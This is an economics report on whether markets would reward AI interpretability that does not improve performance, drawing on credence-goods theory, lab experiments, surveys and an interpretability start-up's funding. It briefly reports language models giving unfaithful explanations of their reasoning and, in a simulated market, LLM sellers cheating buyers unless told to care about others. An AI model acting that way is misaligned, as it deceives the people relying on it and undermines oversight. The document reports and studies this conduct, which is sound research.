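# Would markets reward AI interpretability that does not improve task performance?

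## The question and the economics behind it

Interpretability is the extent to which people can correctly understand why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces its outputs. A bank may want to know why its software turned down a loan, and a safety researcher may want to know whether a capable model behaves well for the reasons its developer hopes. Producing this understanding costs money. The developer can recover the cost by selling a better product if the understanding also improves the system's performance. Otherwise, the developer must find buyers who will pay for the understanding itself, and those buyers may be unable to tell whether they received it. Since the early 1970s, economists have studied qualities that buyers cannot check, in markets such as car repair and medicine. Their work gives reasons to expect that sellers will undersupply such qualities, but also describes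 conditions under which sellers would reveal them voluntarily.

### Interpretability and task performance

Some models are simple enough that a person can follow the whole calculation, such as a credit score that adds points for income and subtracts points for missed payments. Large neural networks are too complex to follow this way because they compute with billions of numbers that no person chose, so engineers often add explanations afterwards. For example, a separate program might list the features of a loan application that lowered its score the most. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, for instance by finding a component that seems to represent a concept and altering it to see whether the output changes. Language models also write reasoning steps in ordinary words before the answer, which a reader can inspect.

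In all of these settings, an explanation is a statement of the reasons given for one output. It is faithful if those reasons match what caused the output. A readable model provides faithful explanations almost by construction. The other forms can be unfaithful because the added program only approximates the network, researchers can misidentify a component, and a model's written steps can leave out the consideration that decided the answer. An invented explanation may look as good as a faithful one.

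Task performance is how well a system does the work people buy it for, as buyers and benchmarks measure it. Interpretability is separable when a developer can add it or leave it out without changing task performance. The clearest case is a program that explains a finished credit model's decisions without changing them. Replacing a neural network with a readable model is a less clear case because accuracy may change. Written reasoning often helps a language model reach the right answer, which gives developers a commercial reason to encourage it, but not to make sure it reflects how the model reached that answer. Mechanistic research sometimes helps engineers find and fix a fault, and buyers then pay for the research indirectly when they buy the improved product. Whether markets would reward interpretability is a hard question only where interpretability does not improve performance.

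### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970, Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer learns their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before paying, but learns the quality of an experience good, such as wine, only by using it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Darby and Karni added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.

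Economists have since applied the term to two different situations, and Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) distinguish them in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. In the first, such as car repair, the customer can tell whether the car runs but not which repair it needed. In the second, the customer knows what they want but can never observe whether they got it. The paper's examples are organic food, tuna from dolphin-friendly fishing and electricity from low-emission plants, where the hidden quality lies in how the product is made. Separable interpretability is closer to the second situation. A buyer who wants faithful explanations but receives merely plausible ones will see no difference in the system's work, and no later breakdown will reveal the substitution.

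AI systems have credence qualities other than interpretability. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) applies the idea to reliability, since a user sees the price, speed and fluency of an answer but often cannot tell whether it was right. The paper cites an experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) in which people could still perceive algorithmic advice as a credence good after repeated use. Users do sometimes discover errors, such as when a citation turns out to be false or a program crashes, but they may never discover that the explanation of a correct answer was unfaithful.

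### Lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of how hidden quality affects a market. Its example is used cars. Owners know how good their cars are and buyers do not, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls.

Akerlof's numerical example shows that this can stop all trade. Suppose car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a potential buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should change hands. But at any price p up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2 and is worth only three quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody will pay p. No cars sell, and the traders forgo an average gain of half a unit per car.

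Akerlof observed that where buyers judge a product by the average of its group, a seller who improves it raises the reputation of the whole group and keeps only a small part of the benefit. By this reasoning, a developer that worked to make its explanations faithful would mostly be adding to the credibility of everyone else who advertises "explainable AI". The analogy is imperfect because the quality of Akerlof's cars is already fixed when the owners decide whether to sell, while a developer decides how much interpretability to build. Akerlof's buyers also care a good deal about quality. If buyers of AI are indifferent to interpretability, their indifference is enough to explain its absence from the market, without a theory of hidden information.

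### Unraveling, and why it often fails

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made a small change in the assumptions, allowing sellers to prove their quality at no cost, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Suppose four developers sell products worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a buyer. If all stay silent, buyers pay the average, 2.5, so the developer with quality 4 gains by disclosing. Buyers then know that the remaining products average 2, so the developer with quality 3 discloses, followed by the developer with quality 2. Only the developer with quality 1 has nothing to gain. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked for interpretability, governments would not need to require disclosure, because developers would know that buyers treat silence as a sign of low quality.

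The result rests on a long list of conditions, which Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, set out in their review of the field:

- quality has a single, well-defined dimension;
- sellers know their own quality completely, and buyers do not;
- disclosure costs nothing;
- competing sellers do not act strategically towards one another;
- buyers will pay something for any improvement;
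- buyers are alike;
- buyers draw the right conclusion from silence;
- everyone knows what range of quality exists.

Interpretability does poorly on this list. It takes several forms, and there is no agreed scale for comparing them. The developer of a large neural network may not know how well anyone can understand it, so it may have no private information to reveal. Proving how interpretable a network is, where possible, is expensive. Whether buyers will pay for any improvement is the question this report examines.

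Economists have worked out what happens when particular conditions fail. If disclosure is costly, only sellers above some quality threshold disclose, and the rest stay silent without much stigma. Disclosure can also sharpen price competition. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, showed that when products have several attributes and buyers differ in what they want, both high-quality and low-quality firms may keep quiet even when disclosure is free. Sometimes the information would hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, none of which wanted to discuss long-term harm even if its own brand was less harmful.

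Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the condition about silence directly with a laboratory game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed the information when it was favourable and withheld it otherwise. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, and senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. Receivers showed this lack of scepticism when they did not get repeated feedback, which is discouraging for credence goods because their buyers lack feedback too.

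These failures do not justify compulsory disclosure in general. Dranove and Jin report that it can help when buyers are unsophisticated, but that it is wasteful when sellers stay silent only because disclosure is costly. It can also discourage sellers from investigating their own products. A drug company that must publish every study of side effects may run fewer studies, and a developer that had to publish every finding about its model's inner workings would have the same incentive. If the law makes sellers disclose only one of a product's several qualities, they may also invest in that one and cut back on the others.

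### Effort goes to what someone measures

That last point is an example of a broader result. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer whose worker has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and expression. Similarly, paying factory workers per item may lead them to make more items of worse quality, or to wear out the machines.

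Suppose a worker divides the day between two tasks, A and B, and an hour on one is as tiring as an hour on the other. The employer pays a bonus for measured output on A and cannot measure B at all. Moving an hour from B to A then raises the worker's pay without making the day more tiring, so the worker spends no time on B, however small the bonus. With a fixed wage, a worker who is willing to put in an ordinary day has no reason to favour A. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract for this reason, even when the employer has an excellent measure of A. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on any other task that competes with it for the worker's attention.

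AI development has this structure because benchmarks and customers constantly measure task performance, while faithful explanation has no comparable measure. Even if interpretability is separable from performance in the product, the two may compete inside the company, where both draw on the same researchers and computing time. A buyer cannot reduce a developer's interest in benchmarks by offering it a fixed wage, as an employer could with an employee. Another remedy in the paper carries over better. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should group tasks by how easy they are to measure and give the two groups to different people. A company can do this by keeping a separate interpretability team whose budget does not depend on product results. This protects the work from competition for staff time, but someone still has to decide to fund the team.

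### Liability and verifiability in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues ran an experiment with 936 students to study how people behave in a market for credence goods when the rules change. Each group had four buyers and four sellers and played for 16 rounds. A buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or serious, and only the seller knew which. A low-quality treatment cost the seller 2 points and fixed only minor problems, while a high-quality treatment cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A fixed problem was worth 10 points to the buyer and an unfixed one nothing. Sellers posted a price for each treatment, and buyers decided whether to trade. If a buyer declined, both sides received 1.6 points.

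The experimenters varied two safeguards. Liability required the seller to provide a treatment good enough to fix the problem, but the seller could still charge for a better one than the buyer received. Verifiability let the buyer see which treatment the seller had provided, so the seller had to charge the matching price but could still provide a treatment that was too weak. The experimenters also varied whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds and whether they could choose among competing sellers, which made 16 versions of the market.

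Standard theory predicts that the market will collapse with neither safeguard. A selfish seller would always provide the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. The buyer would then have an even chance of a cure, worth 5 points on average, and would pay no more than 3, which would leave the seller worse off than not trading. Either safeguard should fully restore trade. With verifiability, sellers should charge 6 and 10 points for the two treatments. They would then earn 4 points on either one and have no motive to cheat.

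The results below come from the markets without competition or recognisable sellers.

| | Neither safeguard | Liability only | Verifiability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Serious problems given the weak treatment | 53% | impossible | 60% | impossible |
| Average price paid (points) | 7.1 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 7.5 |

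Liability worked about as well as predicted, but verifiability had almost no effect. Under verifiability, sellers chose the honest price structure in only about 4 percent of cases. They most often charged 6 for the weak treatment and 8 for the strong one, which looks fair but earns the seller 4 points on the weak treatment and 2 on the strong one. Competition lowered prices by about two points and brought in more buyers, but it didn't reduce the overall rate of weak treatment. Letting buyers recognise sellers did little for efficiency. Even with no safeguards, 27 percent of sellers provided the right treatment in every round, so the predicted market collapse did not happen. Buyers in that market still earned less on average than they would have by staying out.

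For interpretability, the failure of verifiability suggests that rules letting buyers confirm that a product came with an explanation tool or a technical report may not protect them. Buyers in the experiment could confirm what the seller had delivered and were still badly served, because delivery was not the main problem. Liability worked in the experiment, but that result is harder to apply to interpretability. The laboratory software enforced liability perfectly, so it resembled an ideal minimum standard more than a lawsuit. Dulleck and colleagues note that strict liability is difficult to impose in real markets, since a court must be able to verify the outcome. Their buyers also learned after each round whether the treatment had worked, whereas someone who receives an unfaithful explanation usually doesn't find out that it was unfaithful.

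### A model of two AI firms

Zhang and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a model of two competing AI providers. They wrote it for reliability, but the algebra also works if the hidden quality is interpretability. The firms sit at opposite ends of a line of length 1, with buyers spread evenly between them. A buyer's position stands for habit, existing software and other reasons to prefer one supplier. Each firm chooses low or high quality, and then both set prices. The symbols are:

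- t, how strongly buyers dislike moving away from their preferred supplier; a higher t means weaker competition;
- v, the value of interpretability to a buyer;
- λ, the comprehension share, meaning the fraction of buyers who can recognise the quality and act on it;
- ℓ, the inconvenience of the high-quality product, such as extra delay, which every buyer notices;
- c, the extra cost of serving each buyer with high quality;
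- F, the fixed cost of developing it.

In the full model a firm can also spend money on certification to raise λ. Leaving that out keeps the logic visible.

Suppose one firm moves to high quality and the other stays low. Only a fraction λ of buyers count the benefit v, and all of them count the inconvenience, so the average buyer perceives an advantage of λv − ℓ. Let P be the price of the high-quality firm and p the price of its rival. The high-quality firm serves everyone on its side of the buyer who is indifferent between the two, which gives it a market share of

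½ + (λv − ℓ − P + p) / 2t.

Each firm picks the price that maximises its profit given the other's price. Solving the two conditions together, the high-quality firm earns a margin of (3t + λv − ℓ − c)/3 on each buyer and has a market share of (3t + λv − ℓ − c)/6t. Multiplying margin by share and subtracting the fixed cost gives its profit:

(3t + λv − ℓ − c)² / 18t − F.

If both firms stay low, they split the market and each earns t/2. With F at zero, the move therefore raises a firm's profit only if λv is greater than ℓ + c, meaning that the benefit buyers can recognise exceeds the inconvenience and running cost combined. With any fixed cost, the benefit must be larger still.

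Whether the move is profitable depends heavily on λ, the share of buyers who can recognise interpretability. For example, let t = 1, v = 1, ℓ = 0.1 and c = 0.2, so that interpretability is worth more than three times what it costs to run. If λ = 0.2, the firm that moves earns 2.9²/18, or about 0.467, compared with 0.5 for staying put, even if development is free. Its low-quality rival gains, earning about 0.534. With a fixed cost of 0.1, the move pays only if λ is at least about 0.59. Strictly separable interpretability would cause no delay, so ℓ would be zero, but this would lower the threshold only to about 0.49.

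The gap between private and social returns is large here. At λ = 0.2, one interpretable supplier would raise total welfare for any fixed cost below about 0.34, but neither firm would become interpretable at any fixed cost. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. Their welfare total assumes that buyers who could not recognise the quality still benefit from it later. This is reasonable for reliability, since a correct answer helps everyone who gets one, but more doubtful for interpretability, because a buyer who cannot use an explanation may get nothing from it. The total should therefore be read as an upper limit.

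When comprehension is high, competing on quality can leave both developers with lower profits. At λ = 1 and F = 0.1, a firm that is alone in offering high quality earns about 0.66, and its rival earns 0.29. The rival does better to follow, but once both firms offer high quality, each earns 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, less than when both offered low quality, and the gain goes to buyers. The model assumes that better quality brings in no new customers, so the loss to firms might be smaller in a growing market. Still, the result suggests one reason an industry might be slow to make a hidden quality easy to compare.

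### Three failures that look alike

Zhang and colleagues do not include benefits to outsiders in their equations, although they remark that the buyer of an AI system, its user and the party harmed by its errors are often different people. Suppose interpretability is still worth 1 in total, but the buyer receives only 0.2 of it. The remaining 0.8 is an external benefit, which goes to people other than the buyer and seller, such as loan applicants or members of the public exposed to an accident. Suppose also that every buyer recognises the quality perfectly, so that λ = 1. The firm that moves would again earn 0.467 before fixed costs, and the move would fail.

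The figure is the same as before because λ and v enter the profit formula only as a product. The firm earns the same profit whether a fifth of buyers see a value of 1 or all buyers see a value of 0.2. It also earns the same profit if interpretability is worth only 0.2 to buyers and nothing to anyone else. The table compares the three cases when one firm moves alone at a fixed cost of 0.1.

| | Buyers cannot see the quality | Buyers do not want it | The benefit falls on others |
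|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension share, λ | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Value to each buyer | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value to other people | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Change in the firm's profit | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Change in total welfare | +0.24 | −0.15 | +0.24 |

A developer's sales figures do not distinguish these cases, and a lack of interpretable products on the market is consistent with all of them. The difference matters for policy because the market is right to leave interpretability out when buyers do not want it and nobody else benefits. To separate the cases, researchers must show buyers how interpretable products are and see whether they start paying for it. If they do, the obstacle was that they could not see it. Otherwise, researchers still need to find out whether anyone outside the sale would have gained.

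Disclosure addresses the first problem by giving buyers information, but it helps only to the extent that they can understand it. Certification, a third party's statement that a product or firm meets a stated requirement, addresses the same problem and requires less understanding from buyers, provided the certifier is competent and honest. In the example, either measure would have to raise λ from 0.2 to 0.59. Neither helps much when the benefit goes to others, because even a buyer who understood the information perfectly would have a benefit of only 0.2 to pay for. Both can help more if the information also reaches people with other forms of influence over the developer, such as regulators or investors.

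A minimum quality standard, which bars products below a set level from sale, does not depend on buyers, so it can deal with hidden quality and external benefits. In the model, it forces both firms to produce high quality and raises welfare if v − ℓ − c is greater than 2F, where v now includes the benefit to everyone. In the example, this holds if the fixed cost is below 0.35 per firm. If nobody values the quality, the standard adds costs without any benefit. It also requires an inspector who can tell high quality from low, which is a demanding requirement for interpretability.

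Procurement rules change what one large buyer asks for. A government department can hire experts to judge interpretability, which addresses the difficulty of observing it, and can choose to count benefits to the public, which addresses the externality. Suppose that all buyers can recognise interpretability, and that public buyers value it at 1 and private buyers at 0.2. With a fixed cost of 0.1, public buyers would need to make up nearly half the market before a firm invested in it. Refusing to buy anything else would put more pressure on developers than offering to pay more, but procurement affects what private customers get only if the developer sells everyone the same product.

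Liability makes the low-quality product more expensive to supply, so it works even if no buyer understands anything. It also suits external benefits well when the people harmed can sue. With λ at 0.2 and a fixed cost of 0.1, switching to high quality would be profitable only if it saved the firm about 0.39 per buyer in expected damages. Zhang and colleagues tie that saving to the harm that high quality prevents. This is straightforward for reliability but harder to apply to separable interpretability, which leaves the system's outputs unchanged and so prevents harm only if somebody uses the understanding to intervene. Otherwise the law would have to penalise missing or false explanations themselves, and courts would need a way to recognise them.

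## Do buyers pay for explanations when they can see them?

If buyers wanted explanations and could see how much explanation comes with each AI product, competing suppliers might provide them without being required to. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, modelled such a market and concluded that compulsory explanations may be redundant and can leave buyers worse off. Their conclusion depends on how much buyers value explanations. Other researchers have measured this with surveys and simulated purchases, and a few have run related experiments with real money.

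### A market where explanations are visible and free

Mohammadi and colleagues consider two firms whose products rely on AI, such as lenders that use it to decide on loan applications. Buyers see the quality, price and level of explanation that each firm offers. A lender that tells applicants how six of the eight features of their application affected the score offers a higher level of explanation than one that mentions only two. The firms may also offer different kinds of explanation, and buyers differ in which kind suits them. One lender might tell an applicant that her salary was $4,000 below average, while another might tell her that a salary $5,000 higher would have raised her chance of approval above 50 percent.

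Leaving out a constant, a buyer's benefit from a product is

θq − p − m(1 − s)d.

The symbols are:

- q and p, the product's quality and price;
- θ, how much this buyer cares about quality, which ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across buyers;
- s, the level of explanation, from 0 for none to 1 for a full explanation;
- d, the distance between the firm's way of explaining and the one that would suit this buyer best;
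- m, how much buyers mind an explanation that does not suit them.

Quality q costs a firm bq², where b is a constant. Explanations cost nothing, because firms can download programs that produce them for free.

The firms first decide whether to offer explanations, then choose their quality, and finally set their prices. The order is based on the assumption that prices are the easiest to change and a policy on explanations is the hardest. A regulator can require both firms to explain at a level s, or set s as a guideline that each firm may ignore. Without a regulator, each firm picks its own level.

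The results depend on how buyers choose between the firms. If they choose mainly by quality, both firms follow the guideline voluntarily. With b equal to 1, the high-quality firm charges 4/27 and earns 4/81, while its rival charges 2/27 and earns 2/81. These figures don't depend on s or m, so the firms charge and earn the same with full explanations as with none, and buyers keep the whole benefit of the explanations.

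Even in this case, the most favourable one for leaving the market alone, buyers pay nothing extra for explanations. The firms supply them because they are free to provide and because a firm that withheld them would give its rival an advantage. Mohammadi and colleagues say that a fixed cost of explaining would not change the result. By their figures, however, that cost would reduce each firm's earnings by its full amount, compared with what the firm would earn if neither explained anything.

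The outcome is different if buyers choose mainly by explanation and the firms explain in different ways. Explanations then keep the two products distinct, and fuller explanations make them more alike, because a firm that explains everything satisfies every buyer. Suppose the law requires both firms to explain at level s. They choose the same quality, and each can charge m(1 − s), which is all that remains of the difference between them. Each serves half the market and spends 1/(144b) on quality, which leaves a profit of

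m(1 − s)/2 − 1/(144b).

When m and b both equal 1, each firm earns about 0.243 if the law requires half of a full explanation. If the law requires a full explanation, the price falls to zero and each firm loses the 0.007 it spent on quality. Both firms then leave the market, so the law leaves the buyers it was meant to help without a product.

Without any rule, both firms in this market would choose s = 1 − 1/(36bm), which is about 97 percent of a full explanation when m is 1 and 72 percent when buyers care a tenth as much. Both firms stop short of a full explanation even though explaining is free. Neither firm chooses to explain under a guideline set below this level, and only the high-quality firm does under one set above it.

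Mohammadi and colleagues find that a well-chosen mandate generally produces at least as much total welfare as a guideline, but no more when buyers care little about explanations. The argument for having no rule rests mainly on a simplified version of the model, in which firms choose between only two qualities and two prices. In that version, total welfare, the benefit to buyers and the average level of explanation may all be higher without regulation. The simplification suits markets with fairly uniform prices, such as lending at pegged interest rates.

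*Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, the revised version that Mohammadi and colleagues published in *Marketing Science* in 2025, gives less support to the case for no regulation. When the regulator aims only to benefit buyers, flexible rules do better than either full transparency or no regulation. Davis, in *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, gives the example of insurers that use AI to set their rates. Customers may prefer that one or both insurers not explain everything, because this encourages the insurers to offer better products.

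### How the model removes the credence problem

Two of the model's assumptions fit the question of separable interpretability well. Quality and explanation are independent, so a firm can explain more without making its product less accurate. Firms' only motive to explain is to compete for buyers.

Other assumptions in the model remove the difficulty that makes interpretability a credence good. Buyers see the level of explanation before they pay, and all of them understand it, so the comprehension share is 1. The level also measures real information about the decision. A lender can reveal two reasons or six, but it cannot invent six plausible reasons that did not affect the score. If it could, buyers would see the same level of explanation from an honest lender and a dishonest one, and the honest lender would have no advantage.

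A closely related assumption is that explanations are free. Free programs can produce a list of reasons at almost no cost, but that doesn't include the cost of checking that the list matches what happened inside a large neural network. The model therefore describes competition in explanations that firms can supply cheaply and buyers can recognise as true. It also leaves out benefits to anyone other than the two firms and their customers.

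Even if all of this is true, m has to be large enough to matter. Mohammadi and colleagues assume that buyers prefer more explanation, but they do not estimate how strong that preference is.

### What people say they want

People who are not experts in AI say that interpretability matters to them. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. In the first, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that each system be explainable "even if it performs accurately". This comes close to a question about separable interpretability, because participants were asked to assume that the system was accurate.

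On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 4. It was 5 for reviewing parole cases, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising photographs. Nationally representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68. In both countries, high-stakes uses scored about 1.5 points above low-stakes ones. Participants also gave higher ratings when the AI allocated something scarce, such as jobs or medical care.

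However, participants gave up nothing by rating interpretability as important. When Nussberger and colleagues made participants choose between interpretability and accuracy in two later studies, most of the enthusiasm for interpretability faded. Participants prioritized accuracy when stakes were high and resources scarce, the same conditions that had led people to rate interpretability as important.

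Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people to choose an AI system on an organisation's behalf. The options ranged from accurate but opaque to transparent but less accurate. Participants favoured accuracy more in medicine than in hiring, finance or law. Telling some participants that they would have to be able to justify their decision did not change which system they chose. An imagined duty to justify a choice is weaker than a real one, but the result is a reason not to assume that accountability alone will create demand for interpretability.

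Neither trade-off applies directly when interpretability is separable, because the buyer can have both. But the preferences still matter when a developer decides how to spend its budget. A company with one more engineer to assign would please most of these participants by having that engineer improve the system's accuracy.

### Simulated purchases

A choice experiment comes closer to a purchase. Researchers show people versions of a product that differ in features and often in price, ask which they would choose, and work out from many such choices how much each feature matters. König, Wurster and Siewert (2022), in *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, but Not for Green AI*, did this for personal AI assistants with more than 1,000 people in Germany. Respondents valued an assistant that could explain itself, but minor costs were enough to offset that value. They hardly cared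 about energy efficiency, which users also cannot see in the product's performance. In an earlier draft, König and colleagues concluded that consumer demand would hardly bring about explainable AI and that regulation was needed.

The second half of that conclusion does not follow from the experiment, because low willingness to pay could mean that explanations are worth little to users. A case for regulation would need evidence that explanations benefit other people, or that users underestimate how much explanations would help them.

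Business buyers seem more interested. In *How to design a value-based Chatbot for the manufacturing industry*, Berger and von Garrel (2023) asked 162 decision-makers at German manufacturers to consider buying a chatbot that would help employees with internal work. About three quarters took part in buying software for their companies. Each saw ten sets of three offers, picked one offer from each set and said whether they would buy it. The offers differed in reliability, customisation, forms of interaction and transparency. The least transparent chatbots gave no explanations, those at the middle level gave basic statistical ones, and the most transparent explained how they had reached their conclusions.

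Participants preferred the highest level of explanation and found an offer less attractive when its model did not explain itself. Berger and von Garrel write that participants were willing to pay €100 per 1,000 requests for the self-explaining model, but the researchers had set this figure themselves. They calculated each product's price by adding up a fixed charge for every feature, including €100 for a self-explaining model or €25 for an unexplained one. Participants never saw the same product at two different prices, so their choices do not show the most they would have paid. The choices do suggest that explanations were worth an extra €75 to them, about a fifth of the €370 that the researchers took as the average market price.

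Even that figure may be too high because no money changed hands. Nearly half of the participants agreed to buy in all ten rounds, and Berger and von Garrel acknowledge that the prices may have been too low or that participants may have overstated their willingness to buy. Still, a manufacturer has more reason to want explanations than the owner of a personal assistant does, because its employees have to act on the chatbot's answers and an explanation may help them notice a bad one. If that is why managers wanted the feature, they were agreeing to pay for better work, and interpretability was not separable from performance for them.

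The value of an explanation also depends on the outcome it explains. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) used a choice experiment to compare kinds of explanation in settings such as targeted advertising and loan applications. It focused particularly on counterfactual explanations, which say what would have had to be different for the decision to change. These are popular among academics, but users did not like them unless the outcome was bad, such as a refused loan.

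This makes it harder for a lender to attract customers by offering good explanations. People choose a lender before they know whether it will refuse them, and most probably do not expect a refusal. The applicants who later want an explanation most may have given it little weight when they chose where to apply.

### Choices with money at stake

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tests how people choose AI systems when mistakes cost them money. The experiment adapts Akerlof's market for lemons. Its 330 participants each made 30 decisions, judging whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 US cents.

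Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Participants paid no fee to use a system, but they gave up the chance to answer the question themselves. The researchers expected participants to be right about 55 percent of the time on their own.

The researchers varied the number of bad systems among the ten and the information participants saw about each system. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which identified most of the bad systems, but a third of the bad systems scored high despite poor underlying data. A benchmark group of 30 people faced the pool with nine bad systems and saw both accuracy and data quality, which together identified every good system.

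| | Few bad systems | Medium | Many bad systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good systems out of ten | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Bad systems with a high accuracy score | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bad systems with a low accuracy score | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Decisions handed to AI, without full disclosure | 60% | 48% | 33% |
| Extra coins per ten decisions from seeing accuracy | 36 | 24 | 8 (not significant) |
| Extra coins per ten decisions from full disclosure | not tested | not tested | 91 |

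Accuracy scores helped participants choose better systems but did not lead them to use AI significantly more often. In the medium pool, handing over a decision blindly should lose 3 coins on average compared with answering alone, while picking a high-scoring system should gain 3. The score was less useful when bad systems were common, because three of the four high-scoring systems were then bad. Participants who saw no information learned little from feedback over 30 rounds. They used AI too rarely when most systems were good and too often when most were bad.

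Members of the benchmark group could identify a system that was right 90 percent of the time, and almost all of them should have used it for every decision. They handed over only 57.7 percent of decisions, which cost them 147 coins on average, or nearly a fifth of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or continued to distrust the systems.

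The experiment used labels that disclosed only accuracy and data quality, so it does not measure demand for explanations. But it shows how far disclosure can fall short even under good conditions. Accuracy directly affected participants' earnings, the labels were true and simple, and participants learned after every decision whether the answer had been right. A label for interpretability that does not improve task performance might be simple, but it would have none of the other advantages.

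However, suppliers might have a commercial reason to provide explanations if distrust keeps people from using a good system and an explanation could win them over. Nussberger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people avoided a joke-recommending AI system when it seemed opaque, even though they knew it was more accurate than humans. But to overcome distrust, an explanation has to convince customers, and it can do that without being faithful to how the system works.

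### Revealing what an AI adviser is trying to do

An earlier experiment gives more encouraging evidence about one kind of understanding. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used the market that Dulleck and colleagues designed, in which only sellers know whether a buyer needs the cheap or the expensive treatment. Some of the human sellers could let a large language model set their prices and choose treatments. In some versions, the seller also chose the model's objective. The two most popular objectives were maximizing the seller's own profit and maximizing the combined gain of buyer and seller.

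When buyers could see the AI's objective, they favoured sellers whose models pursued the total gain. These sellers took business from human sellers and from those using self-interested models, and the market became more efficient than one with only human participants. The improvement disappeared when the objective was hidden. Buyers with money at stake rewarded sellers for revealing something about why their AI behaved as it did.

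The information was valuable because it helped buyers predict the service and get a better result. A buyer who knew that the model was pursuing the total gain could expect the right treatment. Separable interpretability does not offer this advantage. Buyers in the experiment could also rely on the experimenter to report the objective truthfully. Erlei notes that outside the laboratory, some regulation may be necessary to give buyers reason to believe such disclosures. A developer can easily claim that its model puts customers first, but showing that the model has learned this objective is one aim of interpretability research. The disclosure that worked in the experiment would therefore be hard to provide in practice.

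AI agents that shop on people's behalf might eventually be better at judging such information. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated the same kind of market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both buyers and sellers. In some versions, buyers could verify which treatment they had received. As in the human experiment, these buyers should have looked for sellers who earned the same on both treatments and so had no motive to cheat.

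The simulated buyers focused on low prices and ignored what the margins implied. Over 16 rounds, most of them learned to enter the market, but sellers kept cheating them unless the researchers had instructed the sellers to care about others. The buyers could see the relevant information and did not use it, so replacing human buyers with AI agents does not guarantee a high comprehension share, although more capable models may reason better about sellers' motives.

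### Wanting an explanation and wanting a faithful one

None of these studies tested whether buyers would pay more for a faithful explanation than for one that only looked faithful. Nussberger and colleagues defined an explainable system as one whose way of reaching decisions people can know and understand, so their participants were rating systems that people could actually understand. The German managers chose between written descriptions of a chatbot, without a chatbot to test. In both cases, participants could assume the explanations would be true, which buyers of a real system cannot check.

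Some evidence suggests that buyers would have trouble telling the difference. Hunsicker and colleagues described the same performance to some participants as an accuracy rate and to others as an error rate, and this alone changed how trustworthy the system seemed. Erlei, Cau and colleagues cite an experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter as evidence that explanations can make it harder for people to judge an algorithm's predictions. If so, buyers who pay for explanations to help them judge a system may judge it less accurately as a result.

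A more direct test would let people spend their own money on two products with the same performance and equally convincing explanations. They would be told that an independent party had confirmed the explanations of only one. The price difference would measure how much buyers value faithfulness when someone else has checked it. Without such a test, even a high price for explanations would be weak evidence of demand for interpretability, because a supplier of invented explanations could charge the same price.

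## Companies that sell interpretability, and what their customers pay for

Since 2024, a few start-ups have tried to sell interpretability. Their work for customers is more direct evidence of which parts people will pay for than surveys or simulated purchases are. Goodfire, a San Francisco company, is the best documented of these start-ups. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles, calls it the leader in the field.

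### Goodfire's funding

Goodfire raised $7 million in seed funding in August 2024. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, described a product that would let developers look inside a model and edit its behaviour, with less need for expensive retraining or trial and error. Goodfire also said it aimed to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

In April 2025, investors led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures put another $50 million into Goodfire (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). The AI developer Anthropic was one of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable. He has also argued that interpretability could give a developer a commercial advantage.

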